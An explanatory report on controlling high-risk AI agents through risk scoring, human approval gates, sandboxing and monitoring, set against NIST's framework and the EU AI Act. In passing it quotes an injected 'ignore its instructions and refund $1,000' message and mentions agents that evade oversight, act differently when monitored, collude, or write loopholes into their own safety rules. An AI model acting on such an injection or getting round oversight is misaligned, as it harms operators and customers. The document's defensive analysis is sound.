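# Risk scoring, human approval, sandboxing and continuous monitoring as controls for high-risk AI systems

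## What the four controls are and how they depend on one another

Risk scoring, human approval, sandboxing and continuous monitoring are four controls that organisations use for AI systems whose mistakes could do serious harm. They appear in different combinations in banking, software development, medicine and driverless cars. Much of the guidance on them concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools. An action is a step that changes something outside the system, such as running a command, sending a message or moving money. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 998,481 individual tool uses by its customers' agents. Nearly half were in software engineering, while customer service, finance and sales each made up a few per cent at most.

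In a hypothetical example, an online shop applies all four controls to one action by its customer-service agent. A customer writes that a 900-dollar laptop arrived broken, and the agent looks up the order and proposes a refund. The shop's software scores the refund for risk and holds it until an employee approves it. The agent then issues the refund with credentials that give it access to very little else, and the software logs each step so that staff can review it later.

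### Scoring the refund

*Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences. It is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide divides the work into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists as govern, map, measure and manage.

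A risk score expresses the combination as a number or a category. The simplest method is to multiply the probability of an error by the loss it would cause. If one in fifty refunds of this size is wrong, the expected loss on the 900-dollar laptop is 900 × 0.02, or 18 dollars. At the same error rate, the expected loss on a 12-dollar phone case is 24 cents. The shop might pay the phone case refund at once and hold the laptop refund.

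Many operators use categories instead. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool low, medium or high according to whether it can change anything or only read, what account permissions it needs, how much money is at stake, and whether someone can undo the result (reversibility). The shop might recover a mistaken refund by asking for it back, but it cannot unsend an email. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool uses in its sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified each tool use separately, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

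The customer's message may be an attack. OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. If a language model reads that message to score the request's risk, the same text can lead it to give a low score. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, therefore advises operators to let fixed rules determine the final score. The rules use the type of action, the resource it involves, and signals such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. A model may also assess the risk, but the rules then check its assessment.

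Any such check can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or holds. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests, of which 20 are fraudulent. The scoring rules pass 4 of the 20, a miss rate of 20%, and hold 49 of the 980 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Three quarters of the 65 requests in the queue are honest, even though both rates are respectable, because honest customers are so much more common.

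A score only sorts. Unless something else acts on it, all 20 fraudulent refunds go out.

### Holding it for a person

An approval gate is a point where an action waits until a person allows or refuses it. AWS suggests a baseline that sorts actions into risk tiers and applies the same controls to every action in a tier. Agents read data freely, one reviewer approves each low-risk change, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter checks, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. The laptop refund is a financial transaction, so it falls in the strict tier.

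A reviewer who sees only the proposed action can do little except agree, so AWS recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences. In the shop example, the reviewer would see the customer's photograph of the laptop and the two other refunds on the same account this year. AWS also recommends a time limit. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the software falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

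Human approval can catch a fraud that no rule anticipated if the reviewer is fresh and has good information. But it depends on the reviewer's attention, which fails in two known ways. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as requests pile up. For example, an employee who has just approved forty honest refunds reads the next one less carefully. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, though it offers this as engineering advice, without measurements. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, and it can affect the first request of the day as easily as the last. NIST cautions that people often see AI systems as more objective than humans, whether or not they are, and this perception helps explain the bias.

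Standing permissions can reduce the number of requests waiting for review. A reviewer approves a pattern once, such as refunds under 20 dollars for parcels the courier has marked as lost, and later requests that fit it proceed without review. AWS accepts this for routine work but points out that the human judgement happens only once, when the reviewer grants the permission. It advises operators to keep each permission narrow and revocable, and either to exclude higher-risk actions or to have reviewers reconfirm permission for them at intervals.

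The arrangement described so far, in which a person must approve an action before it happens, is usually called "human in the loop". A person "on the loop" supervises while the system acts and can step in. In the shop, a manager would watch refunds go out and could halt them. This second arrangement can handle far more actions, but the manager has to notice a problem in time, and some of the harm may already have happened. Approval becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Experienced users of its coding agent approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more often. Anthropic also estimates that 73% of all tool uses have a human in the loop "in some way", but it uses the term loosely, so the figure is not a count of approvals.

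### Limiting what the agent can reach

The employee approves the refund, and the agent carries it out inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a system can reach. The shop has given the agent a credential that can refund an existing order to the card that paid for it, up to 1,000 dollars at a time and 20 times a day. The agent cannot change prices or open the records of customers who have not written in. Giving a system only the access its task needs is called the principle of least privilege.

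These limits hold whether or not anyone understands what the agent is doing. If an attacker takes complete control of it, the shop loses at most 20,000 dollars a day. Security staff call the extent of the possible damage the blast radius.

But a sandbox does not check whether a permitted action is legitimate, so any access that makes the agent useful can also be used for harm. A fraudulent refund of 900 dollars to the right card is within every limit and goes through just as an honest one would. Tightening the sandbox to block it would also block honest refunds of the same amount.

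### Watching afterwards

Continuous monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of a system's behaviour for as long as the system is in use, with someone able to act on that evidence. The shop's log holds the customer's message, the score, the reviewer's name and decision, and the payment. A month later an analyst notices that eleven customers have sent the same photograph of a broken laptop, which no reviewer could have seen from a single request. The shop suspends the agent's credential and adds a rule about repeated photographs.

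By then it has paid eleven refunds. Monitoring can shorten the delay, since an automatic alert may come within seconds while a quarterly audit takes months. But monitoring mostly finds harm after the harm has begun, so its value depends on what staff can do next. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST and two US security agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors themselves, shutting the activity down, and checking the containment before the agent resumes work.

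### How one control's failure reaches the others

Of the 20 fraudulent requests, the scoring rules passed 4, which nobody reviewed. The other 16 went to an employee, who wrongly approved 2. The shop therefore paid 6 of the 20, a combined miss rate of 30%. That is higher than the miss rate of either the scoring rules (4 in 20, or 20%) or the employee (2 in 16, or 12.5%).

Two checks did worse than one because the employee saw only what the rules had flagged, so a miss by either let a fraud through. If the employee had examined every request independently, a fraud would have succeeded only when both missed it, and the combined miss rate would have been the product of the two individual rates. But the employee would have had to read 1,000 requests instead of 65, and approval fatigue would have reduced the gain. The shop can also make the rules stricter, which sends the employee more frauds along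 with many more honest requests. How strict the rules should be depends on how the cost of the employee's time compares with the losses it prevents.

The sandbox and monitoring cover the 4 refunds that no person saw. The sandbox caps each at 1,000 dollars. The shop can learn of them only through monitoring, and only if staff also sample refunds that the rules passed. If staff review only the held refunds, they can measure the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate.

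Review depends in turn on sandboxing, because a good sandbox leaves fewer actions to judge. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that only a small share of the agent's actions need review by its automatic classifier, because sandboxing and lists of permitted commands already cover many of the rest. This is the company's account of its own product, but the mechanism is plausible, and it also applies to human reviewers, who tire less when the sandbox leaves them fewer requests to judge.

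OpenAI advises operators to layer several safeguards because a single one is unlikely to protect enough. The layers add more protection when they fail for different reasons. A clever message from a fraudulent customer can mislead the agent, then the model that scores the request, and then the employee, if the employee relies on the agent's summary. The cap on the credential still applies because it does not depend on how anyone reads the message.

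Residual risk is the risk that remains after an operator has applied its controls. For the shop, it is 6 refunds of up to 900 dollars each, or at most 5,400 dollars, less whatever the shop recovers. NIST considers trying to remove all risk counterproductive, and wants providers to document the residual risk so that users know about it.

### Scoring a system once, or each action as it comes

The shop's software scored one refund, but an organisation can also assess a whole system before putting it into use. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of information security, describes a review that covers, among other things, what untrusted content an agent takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, and how much damage it could cause (its blast radius). The shop's agent takes in strangers' emails, can issue refunds in the shop's name, and has a blast radius of 20,000 dollars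 a day.

An assessment of this kind determines which controls the system gets, but it does not distinguish a 12-dollar refund from a 900-dollar one. Scoring each action does, but it can miss the combined effect of many small actions, since ninety refunds of 10 dollars each look harmless one at a time. Assessments also become outdated. NIST notes that measuring risk early in a system's life may give a different result from measuring it later.

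Anthropic's guide puts the agent-specific risk near zero when an agent takes in no untrusted content. That seems too low as a general rule, because agents also go wrong without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA call the serious cases "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits without being directed to by the operator or an adversary.

### "High-risk" and "Super Intelligence"

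Whole-system assessments often label a system "high-risk", a term with two meanings. In the European Union's AI Act, it is a legal category that imposes duties on the companies that supply and use the system. Elsewhere, it is a judgement about consequences. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, uses the second meaning in a framework for its examiners. It announced the framework on November 4, 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026). In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory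 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

The name in these titles comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Another law firm, Wiley Rein, explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not change the legal definition of AI or alter earlier documents, so the AI RMF of 2023 keeps its name.

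Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities outside the US government. Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on several agencies' websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". In federal usage, "SI" covers ordinary software. The OCC states that it prepared its framework "with the assistance of SI", and the shop's refund agent would be an "SI agent".

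## The NIST framework and where each control belongs in a system's life

Somebody set up the controls in the shop example before the refund request arrived, by choosing which refunds to hold, capping the agent's credential at 1,000 dollars and assigning an analyst to read the log. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide to making decisions like these over the whole life of a system. Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it after three public workshops and two drafts. It is voluntary and covers any sector and any use of AI.

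### The four functions and the stages of a system's life

NIST divides the Govern, Map, Measure and Manage functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result, such as a documented process or a finished test, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. Organisations may choose the parts they need and, once they have some governance in place, apply them in any order.

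Govern applies to the whole organisation. Managers decide who answers for AI risks, what training staff need and how much risk is acceptable. Most users then move on to Map, where the people responsible for a system write down what it is for, who will use it, whom it could hurt and how badly, and make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under Measure, they test the system and keep testing it while it runs. Under Manage, they act on the results, for example by spending money on the worst risks or switching the system off.

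NIST describes a system's life by the tasks people carry out at each stage. In design, they settle the system's purpose and requirements and gather data. In development, they build, train and test the model. In deployment, they pilot the system, check that it works with older systems and complies with the law, and decide how people will use it. In operation and monitoring, the operator runs the system and regularly reviews its output and effects. Testing takes place in every stage, and staff can plan it as early as design.

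Different companies often handle different stages. The shop did not train the model behind its agent, and NIST warns that developers often do not know how others will use their systems. Deployers may not notice that their own use carries risks the developer never considered. A model's maker may have tested it thoroughly for false or offensive answers without checking what happens when it can refund 900 dollars, so the shop has to assess that risk itself.

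### Where the four controls fit

NIST does not tie its subcategories to particular stages, but their wording usually implies one. The table places the controls on that basis.

| Control | Stage | Subcategories | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scoring | Design | Map 1.5, Map 5.1 | Sets a risk tolerance and estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be |
| Risk scoring | Deployment | Manage 1.1 to 1.4 | Decides whether to go ahead, ranks the risks, chooses responses to the worst ones and documents what remains |
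| Human approval | Design | Govern 3.2, Map 3.5 | Defines who oversees the system and how, and assesses that process |
| Human approval | Operation | Manage 4.1 | Gives people a way to appeal against the system's decisions and override them |
| Sandboxing | Design and development | Map 4.2, Manage 1.3 | Identifies the internal controls on each component and plans how to reduce the worst risks |
| Sandboxing | Development and deployment | Measure 2.6, Measure 2.7 | Evaluates security and checks that the system fails safely |
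| Continuous monitoring | Design | Govern 1.5 | Plans regular reviews of its own risk management and assigns the work |
| Continuous monitoring | Operation | Measure 2.4, Manage 4.1 | Watches the system's behaviour in production and carries out the monitoring plan |
| Continuous monitoring | Operation | Manage 2.4 | Overrides, disconnects or switches off a system whose results depart from its intended use |

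Like the refund score, Map 5.1 uses likelihood and magnitude. NIST wants the estimates based on evidence such as past uses in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. A shop with no refund history could start from other retailers' fraud rates.

An operator could meet the framework's subcategories on human oversight without requiring anyone to approve anything. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define people's roles in overseeing AI systems, and Map 3.5 calls for a defined, assessed and documented oversight process. NIST accepts arrangements from fully manual to fully autonomous, and gives video compression as a case that may need no oversight.

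NIST also says that how far people feel able to challenge an AI system's output is an open research question, and suggests collecting data on how often they overrule it. The shop could easily do this from its refund queue. If its employee refused 14 of the 65 refunds, the overrule rate would be about 22%. If that rate later fell to 5% with the same mix of requests, the shop would have good reason to suspect approval fatigue.

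The NIST framework has no subcategory for sandboxing and does not use the word. The closest subcategories cover internal controls, security and failing safely in general terms. This is probably because of when NIST wrote the framework. NIST defines an AI system by its outputs, "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions", and a system that only predicts has few credentials to restrict. An organisation could therefore work through all 72 subcategories and still give an agent far more access than it needs.

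The "ongoing monitoring" in Govern 1.5 applies to the organisation's risk management process, including how often managers review it. Measure 2.4 covers monitoring of the AI system itself. Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that includes user feedback, appeals, incident response, recovery and the system's retirement. An operator who meets only Govern 1.5 may run its risk management process well without knowing what its agent is doing.

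### From a risk tolerance to a decision

Suppose the shop's owners will accept up to 4,000 dollars in fraudulent refunds per 1,000 requests, and record that figure as their risk tolerance under Map 1.5. As calculated earlier, 6 frauds get through in tests before launch at up to 900 dollars each, or up to 5,400 dollars in total. The agent fails Measure 2.6, which covers safety and requires the remaining risk to stay within the tolerance.

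Under Manage 1.3, an organization can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The shop could mitigate the risk with stricter scoring rules. If the rules passed 2 frauds instead of 4, and the employee still missed one in eight of the other 18, an average of 4.25 frauds would get through, costing up to 3,825 dollars. Insurance would transfer the loss. Barring the agent from refunds above 500 dollars would avoid the largest losses but inconvenience some customers with broken laptops.

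The owners could also accept the risk by raising their tolerance to 6,000 dollars, and the agent would then pass unchanged. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, and tells organisations to set a reasonable one where no law or industry rule does. The closest thing to a fixed limit is its advice to stop development and deployment safely when the risk is unacceptable, for example when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or the risk is catastrophic.

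Once the owners have chosen a response, they decide under Manage 1.1 whether to launch, and they document the residual risk under Manage 1.4.

### When monitoring finds something

After the shop's analyst notices the eleven identical photographs, staff suspend the agent's credential, which is the kind of mechanism Manage 2.4 calls for. They could add the rule about repeated photographs and restart the agent the same afternoon, but the discovery also casts doubt on the estimates behind the other controls.

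So the shop returns to Map. It had assumed that one large refund in fifty was wrong. If the new evidence shows that one in thirty is wrong, the expected loss on a 900-dollar laptop rises from 18 dollars to 30, and it may be worth holding some refunds that the shop used to pay at once.

Measure comes next, because nobody yet knows how well the new rule works. Staff can run it on past requests and count the frauds it catches and the honest customers it blocks, such as a couple who both write in about the same parcel. Measure 1.2 also calls for regular checks on whether existing controls still work, so this is a good time to retest the old scoring rules and measure the employee's miss rate again. The owners then return to Manage 1.1 and decide whether the agent should resume.

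NIST expects organisations to keep repeating this cycle as a system and its surroundings change, partly because risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. The framework does not specify how serious a finding must be before the operator starts again, so the shop needs its own rule, such as a full review after any fraud involving more than five customers.

### Does the framework reach single actions?

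The NIST framework addresses systems, while risk scores and approval gates apply to individual actions, so the framework doesn't determine whether a particular $900 refund should wait for a person. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It says the four functions provide a vocabulary for managing risk but "lack agent-specific operationalization". NIST finished the framework before agents with lasting memory and their own tools were widely used.

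The NIST framework sets no thresholds, so two shops could run the same agent, lose the same amount to fraud and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe, and both could correctly claim to follow the framework.

NIST meant organisations to fill in the details through profiles. A profile applies the framework's functions and subcategories to one setting, such as hiring, based on that setting's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. An organisation can also write a current profile of how it manages AI risk now and a target profile of what it wants to achieve, then plan how to close the gaps between them. For example, a shop's target profile might set a maximum miss rate of 10% for its risk-scoring rules and require a second reviewer for refunds above 500 dollars.

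This reply seems right about thresholds. A shop can absorb a few bad refunds, but the same error rate could be intolerable for prescriptions, so a single threshold would be wrong for most users. The reply is only partly convincing about actions, because NIST prescribes no template for profiles and an author can complete one without mentioning any action.

But the gap is narrower than the objection implies, because the scoring rules and the approval gate are parts of the system. Under the Measure function, the shop can test how often they fail, even though no subcategory determines whether a particular refund should be approved. The framework doesn't help the shop write the rules. A profile might, depending on how specific it is.

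### Berkeley's profile for AI agents

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a profile for AI agents by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues. The profile builds on the NIST framework and addresses agents that plan over several steps, use tools and delegate work to other agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes it in detail.

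The profile has six levels of autonomy. At L0 a person controls the system directly, and at L5 the system is fully autonomous and the user only observes. Controls are meant to increase with autonomy, so agents at L4 and L5 need extra oversight, including an emergency shutdown, comprehensive logs and role-based permissions. A single level per agent is a coarse measure, because an agent's autonomy can vary by task. The shop's agent, for example, pays for phone cases unaided but waits for permission to buy laptops.

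Oversight has three tiers. Automated monitoring covers routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical issues. The tiers apply to single actions, since any high-risk or anomalous action triggers a mandatory human review. The Berkeley team also wants a person to approve anything an agent sends externally, and wants operators to check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The rule on external messages would be expensive for the shop if it covered every reply to a customer.

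NIST never mentions sandboxing, but the profile recommends it when an operator cannot follow an agent's reasoning well enough. The operator should then treat the agent as untrusted, keep it in a robust sandbox and monitor it strictly. Access outside the agent's permitted scope, or a risk score above a set threshold, should trigger an automatic shutdown. The shutdown can be partial. For example, the shop could stop the agent from issuing refunds but let it keep answering questions about deliveries. Staff would have to investigate the cause and make any necessary repairs before a full restart.

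According to PPC Land, the profile also acknowledges problems with its approach. Agents can work at a volume and speed that no human reviewer can match. Detailed logs, which the other controls depend on, can amount to continuous surveillance of the people who use the system. Many techniques for measuring an agent's risks are still underdeveloped, particularly those for deception and long-term harms.

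Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) is a sharper critique. It accepts that the profile identifies real dangers, such as agents that undermine oversight or collude with one another, but argues that the proposed controls assume the condition that is in doubt, because they rely on methods designed for a single model producing a single answer.

The criticism is stronger against controls that rely on the agent's cooperation. A stop instruction does little if the agent has begun to evade oversight, but people can still revoke its credential at the payment company. The critique's title points to a subtler weakness, which the Berkeley team also raised. An agent that helps draft its own safety rules could slip in a loophole. The practical answer is for people to write those rules and store them where the agent cannot change them.

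Others also regard the work as unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked the areas where AI security most needs progress. A risk management framework for agents came tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness. Better permission systems for agents, which bear directly on sandboxes and approval gates, came third in importance. One author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market. Independent reviewers checked it for bias, but the rankings reflect the opinions of a small group.

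In banking, the OCC has taken on part of the same task, with illustrative risk tiers for agents.

### Monitoring systems in use

The framework calls for monitoring in production but gives little guidance on how to do it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation studied the practice in 2025 through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), sorts monitoring into six categories and describes problems in each. The shop examples in the table are hypothetical.

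| Category | What staff check | Example in the shop | A problem in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of wrong refunds each month | Correct answers for comparison come late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent | Whether refunds go out on time | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are clear and useful to people | Whether customers understand a refusal | Little research covers how people and AI systems affect each other |
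| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system | Messages that tell the agent to ignore its instructions | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and internal rules | Consumer law and the model maker's terms of use | Rules change and differ from place to place |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system has wide effects on people | Whether some groups of customers face more refusals | No settled measures of benefit to people exist |

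The lack of correct answers makes a miss rate especially hard to measure. The shop may learn that a refund was fraudulent weeks later, or never. Until then, a missed fraud looks like an honest refund in the log, and the scoring rules appear better than they are. Staff can get an estimate sooner by investigating a sample of paid refunds by hand, but this takes time. With only 4 missed frauds per 1,000 requests, a sample of 100 would usually contain none.

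Several problems affect every category. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and participants were often unsure what to measure. Human review raises costs and becomes harder to sustain as use grows. Monitoring can also intrude on privacy, because the records used to trace faults may contain customers' personal details.

The workshops also left basic questions open. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether a fixed schedule or particular events should prompt a new evaluation. Another asked who could act on a finding. The shop's analyst needs either the power to suspend the credential or a colleague with that power who can be reached at weekends.

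This is evidence of what practitioners find difficult, not of how often monitoring fails. The workshop quotations come from staff notes, and two reviewers sorted them into themes. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

Progress since then has been partial. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin dated November 2, reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people and still lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. NIST also wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility for incidents. The key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October also cover monitoring.

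### Control overlays and the draft of version 2.0

NIST is also working on more concrete security guidance through a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53, to a particular kind of system. NIST planned to give an update on the project at a workshop on January 14, 2026. An unsigned web guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, later described the overlays for generative AI and agents as unscheduled but expected in the second half of 2026, which is weak evidence for a release date.

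For sandboxing, the overlays could matter more than the AI RMF. The catalogue covers specific measures such as access limits, so an overlay for agents could set out which credentials an operator should restrict and how.

On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, for public comment. The graphic with the announcement includes Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the four functions appear to have carried over. The draft may change after the comments come in, and version 1.0 remains the latest finished text.

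Some of the pressure to revise the framework was political. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes on its page for version 1.0. This could affect the guidance on human approval, because Govern 3.2, on roles in overseeing AI systems, belongs to a category about diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. If NIST removes that category, the subcategory may have to move and be renumbered. Organisations that cite subcategory numbers in their own policies should check them against the final version.

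### What legal weight it has

The AI RMF creates no legal duties, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. NIST designed the framework to work under any legal system, and says organisations that use it must still follow the laws and industry rules that already apply to them. Under Govern 1.1, they should understand, manage and document those requirements.

A legislature can change that by crediting companies that follow the framework, for example with a defence in court. The value of the credit depends on the statute, including whether it names a version of the framework. Such a defence would be hard to judge, because a court would have to decide what counts as following a document with no thresholds or compulsory steps. A company that wanted to rely on the defence would do best to keep its risk tolerance, test results and reasons for launching on file.

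Evidence that the framework reduces harm would strengthen the case for giving such credit. When NIST published version 1.0, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check whether the framework had improved how they handled risk. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

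## The European Union's AI Act and its duties for high-risk systems

The NIST framework is voluntary, but from December 2027 a bank in the European Union that uses AI to decide who gets a loan will have legal duties that overlap with much of it. These duties come from the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force in August 2024 and which the EU amended in July 2026. The Act bans a few uses of AI, requires openness about some others, and reserves its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk.

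Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Both definitions appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds its own software is both.

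### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk through product law or a list of uses. The product route covers AI that is a product or a safety component of one, where EU law requires a third-party assessment of that product. AI in medical devices can qualify this way. The July amendment clarified that a component that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

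Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Under essential services, one entry covers software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness but excludes software that detects financial fraud.

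The refund agent from the earlier example is therefore not legally high-risk, even though its credential lets it pay out 20,000 dollars a day. If the shop also sold laptops on instalments and let the agent judge which customers could afford them, the agent would be high-risk.

The Act classifies systems by their purpose, unlike the OCC's framework for American banks. A program that ranks job applications is on the EU's list of high-risk uses even if it can only display the ranking, while a coding agent that can delete a company's customer database is not. This leaves a gap for AI agents, because much of their danger comes from what they can access.

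Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. A program that only finds duplicate job applications would plausibly qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities on request.

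The European Commission accepted comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* until 23 July 2026. The exemption from high-risk classification may prove narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Under the draft, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, according to a summary on Mondaq. Having an employee sign each decision would therefore not take a lender's scoring software out of the high-risk category.

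### What the provider must do before release

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also revise the estimates using data from real use. The Act defines risk much as NIST does.

Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, and judge the residual risk acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so two providers of credit-scoring software could set different limits on wrongful refusals. Article 9 requires an assessment of the system as a whole, not a risk score for each loan decision.

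Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that the provider and the deployer can trace risky situations and monitor its operation.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but this is a weak requirement because a loan officer can know about the bias and still accept a bad recommendation.

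The Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank could therefore let the software decide most loans while an employee watches for anomalies. Other laws may limit this. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

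In the Act, an "AI regulatory sandbox" is a scheme in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time before release. Unlike a technical sandbox, it does not restrict an agent's access to files or credentials. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The Act's closest provision to a technical sandbox is Article 15, which includes cybersecurity requirements.

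### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) requires human approval in remote biometric identification, where software identifies people at a distance by, for example, comparing faces on a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a system that unlocks a door for staff.

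The arrangement is stricter than the shop's queue because both people must agree. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. That rate rises towards one in ten if both rely on the same high similarity score, or if the second checker can see what the first decided. Requiring them to verify the match separately helps keep the first decision from influencing the second, but does little about their shared reliance on the score.

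The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the safeguard may be missing where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Monitoring and reporting after release

The deployer's duties begin when it starts using the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer such as a bank must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

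Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months of logs could be too little to reveal discrimination at an employer that hires twenty people a year. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, and they keep the logs under that law too.

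Under Article 72, the provider has a parallel duty to collect and analyse evidence of the system's performance for as long as customers use it. The provider can see patterns that no single customer could. If forty banks use the same scoring software, each may refuse only a few more Italian applicants than expected, but the combined figures leave little doubt that the software is treating Italian applicants differently.

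The provider must report any serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the maximum time allowed for reporting, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

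| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes over the reporting duties. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, which covers the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours.

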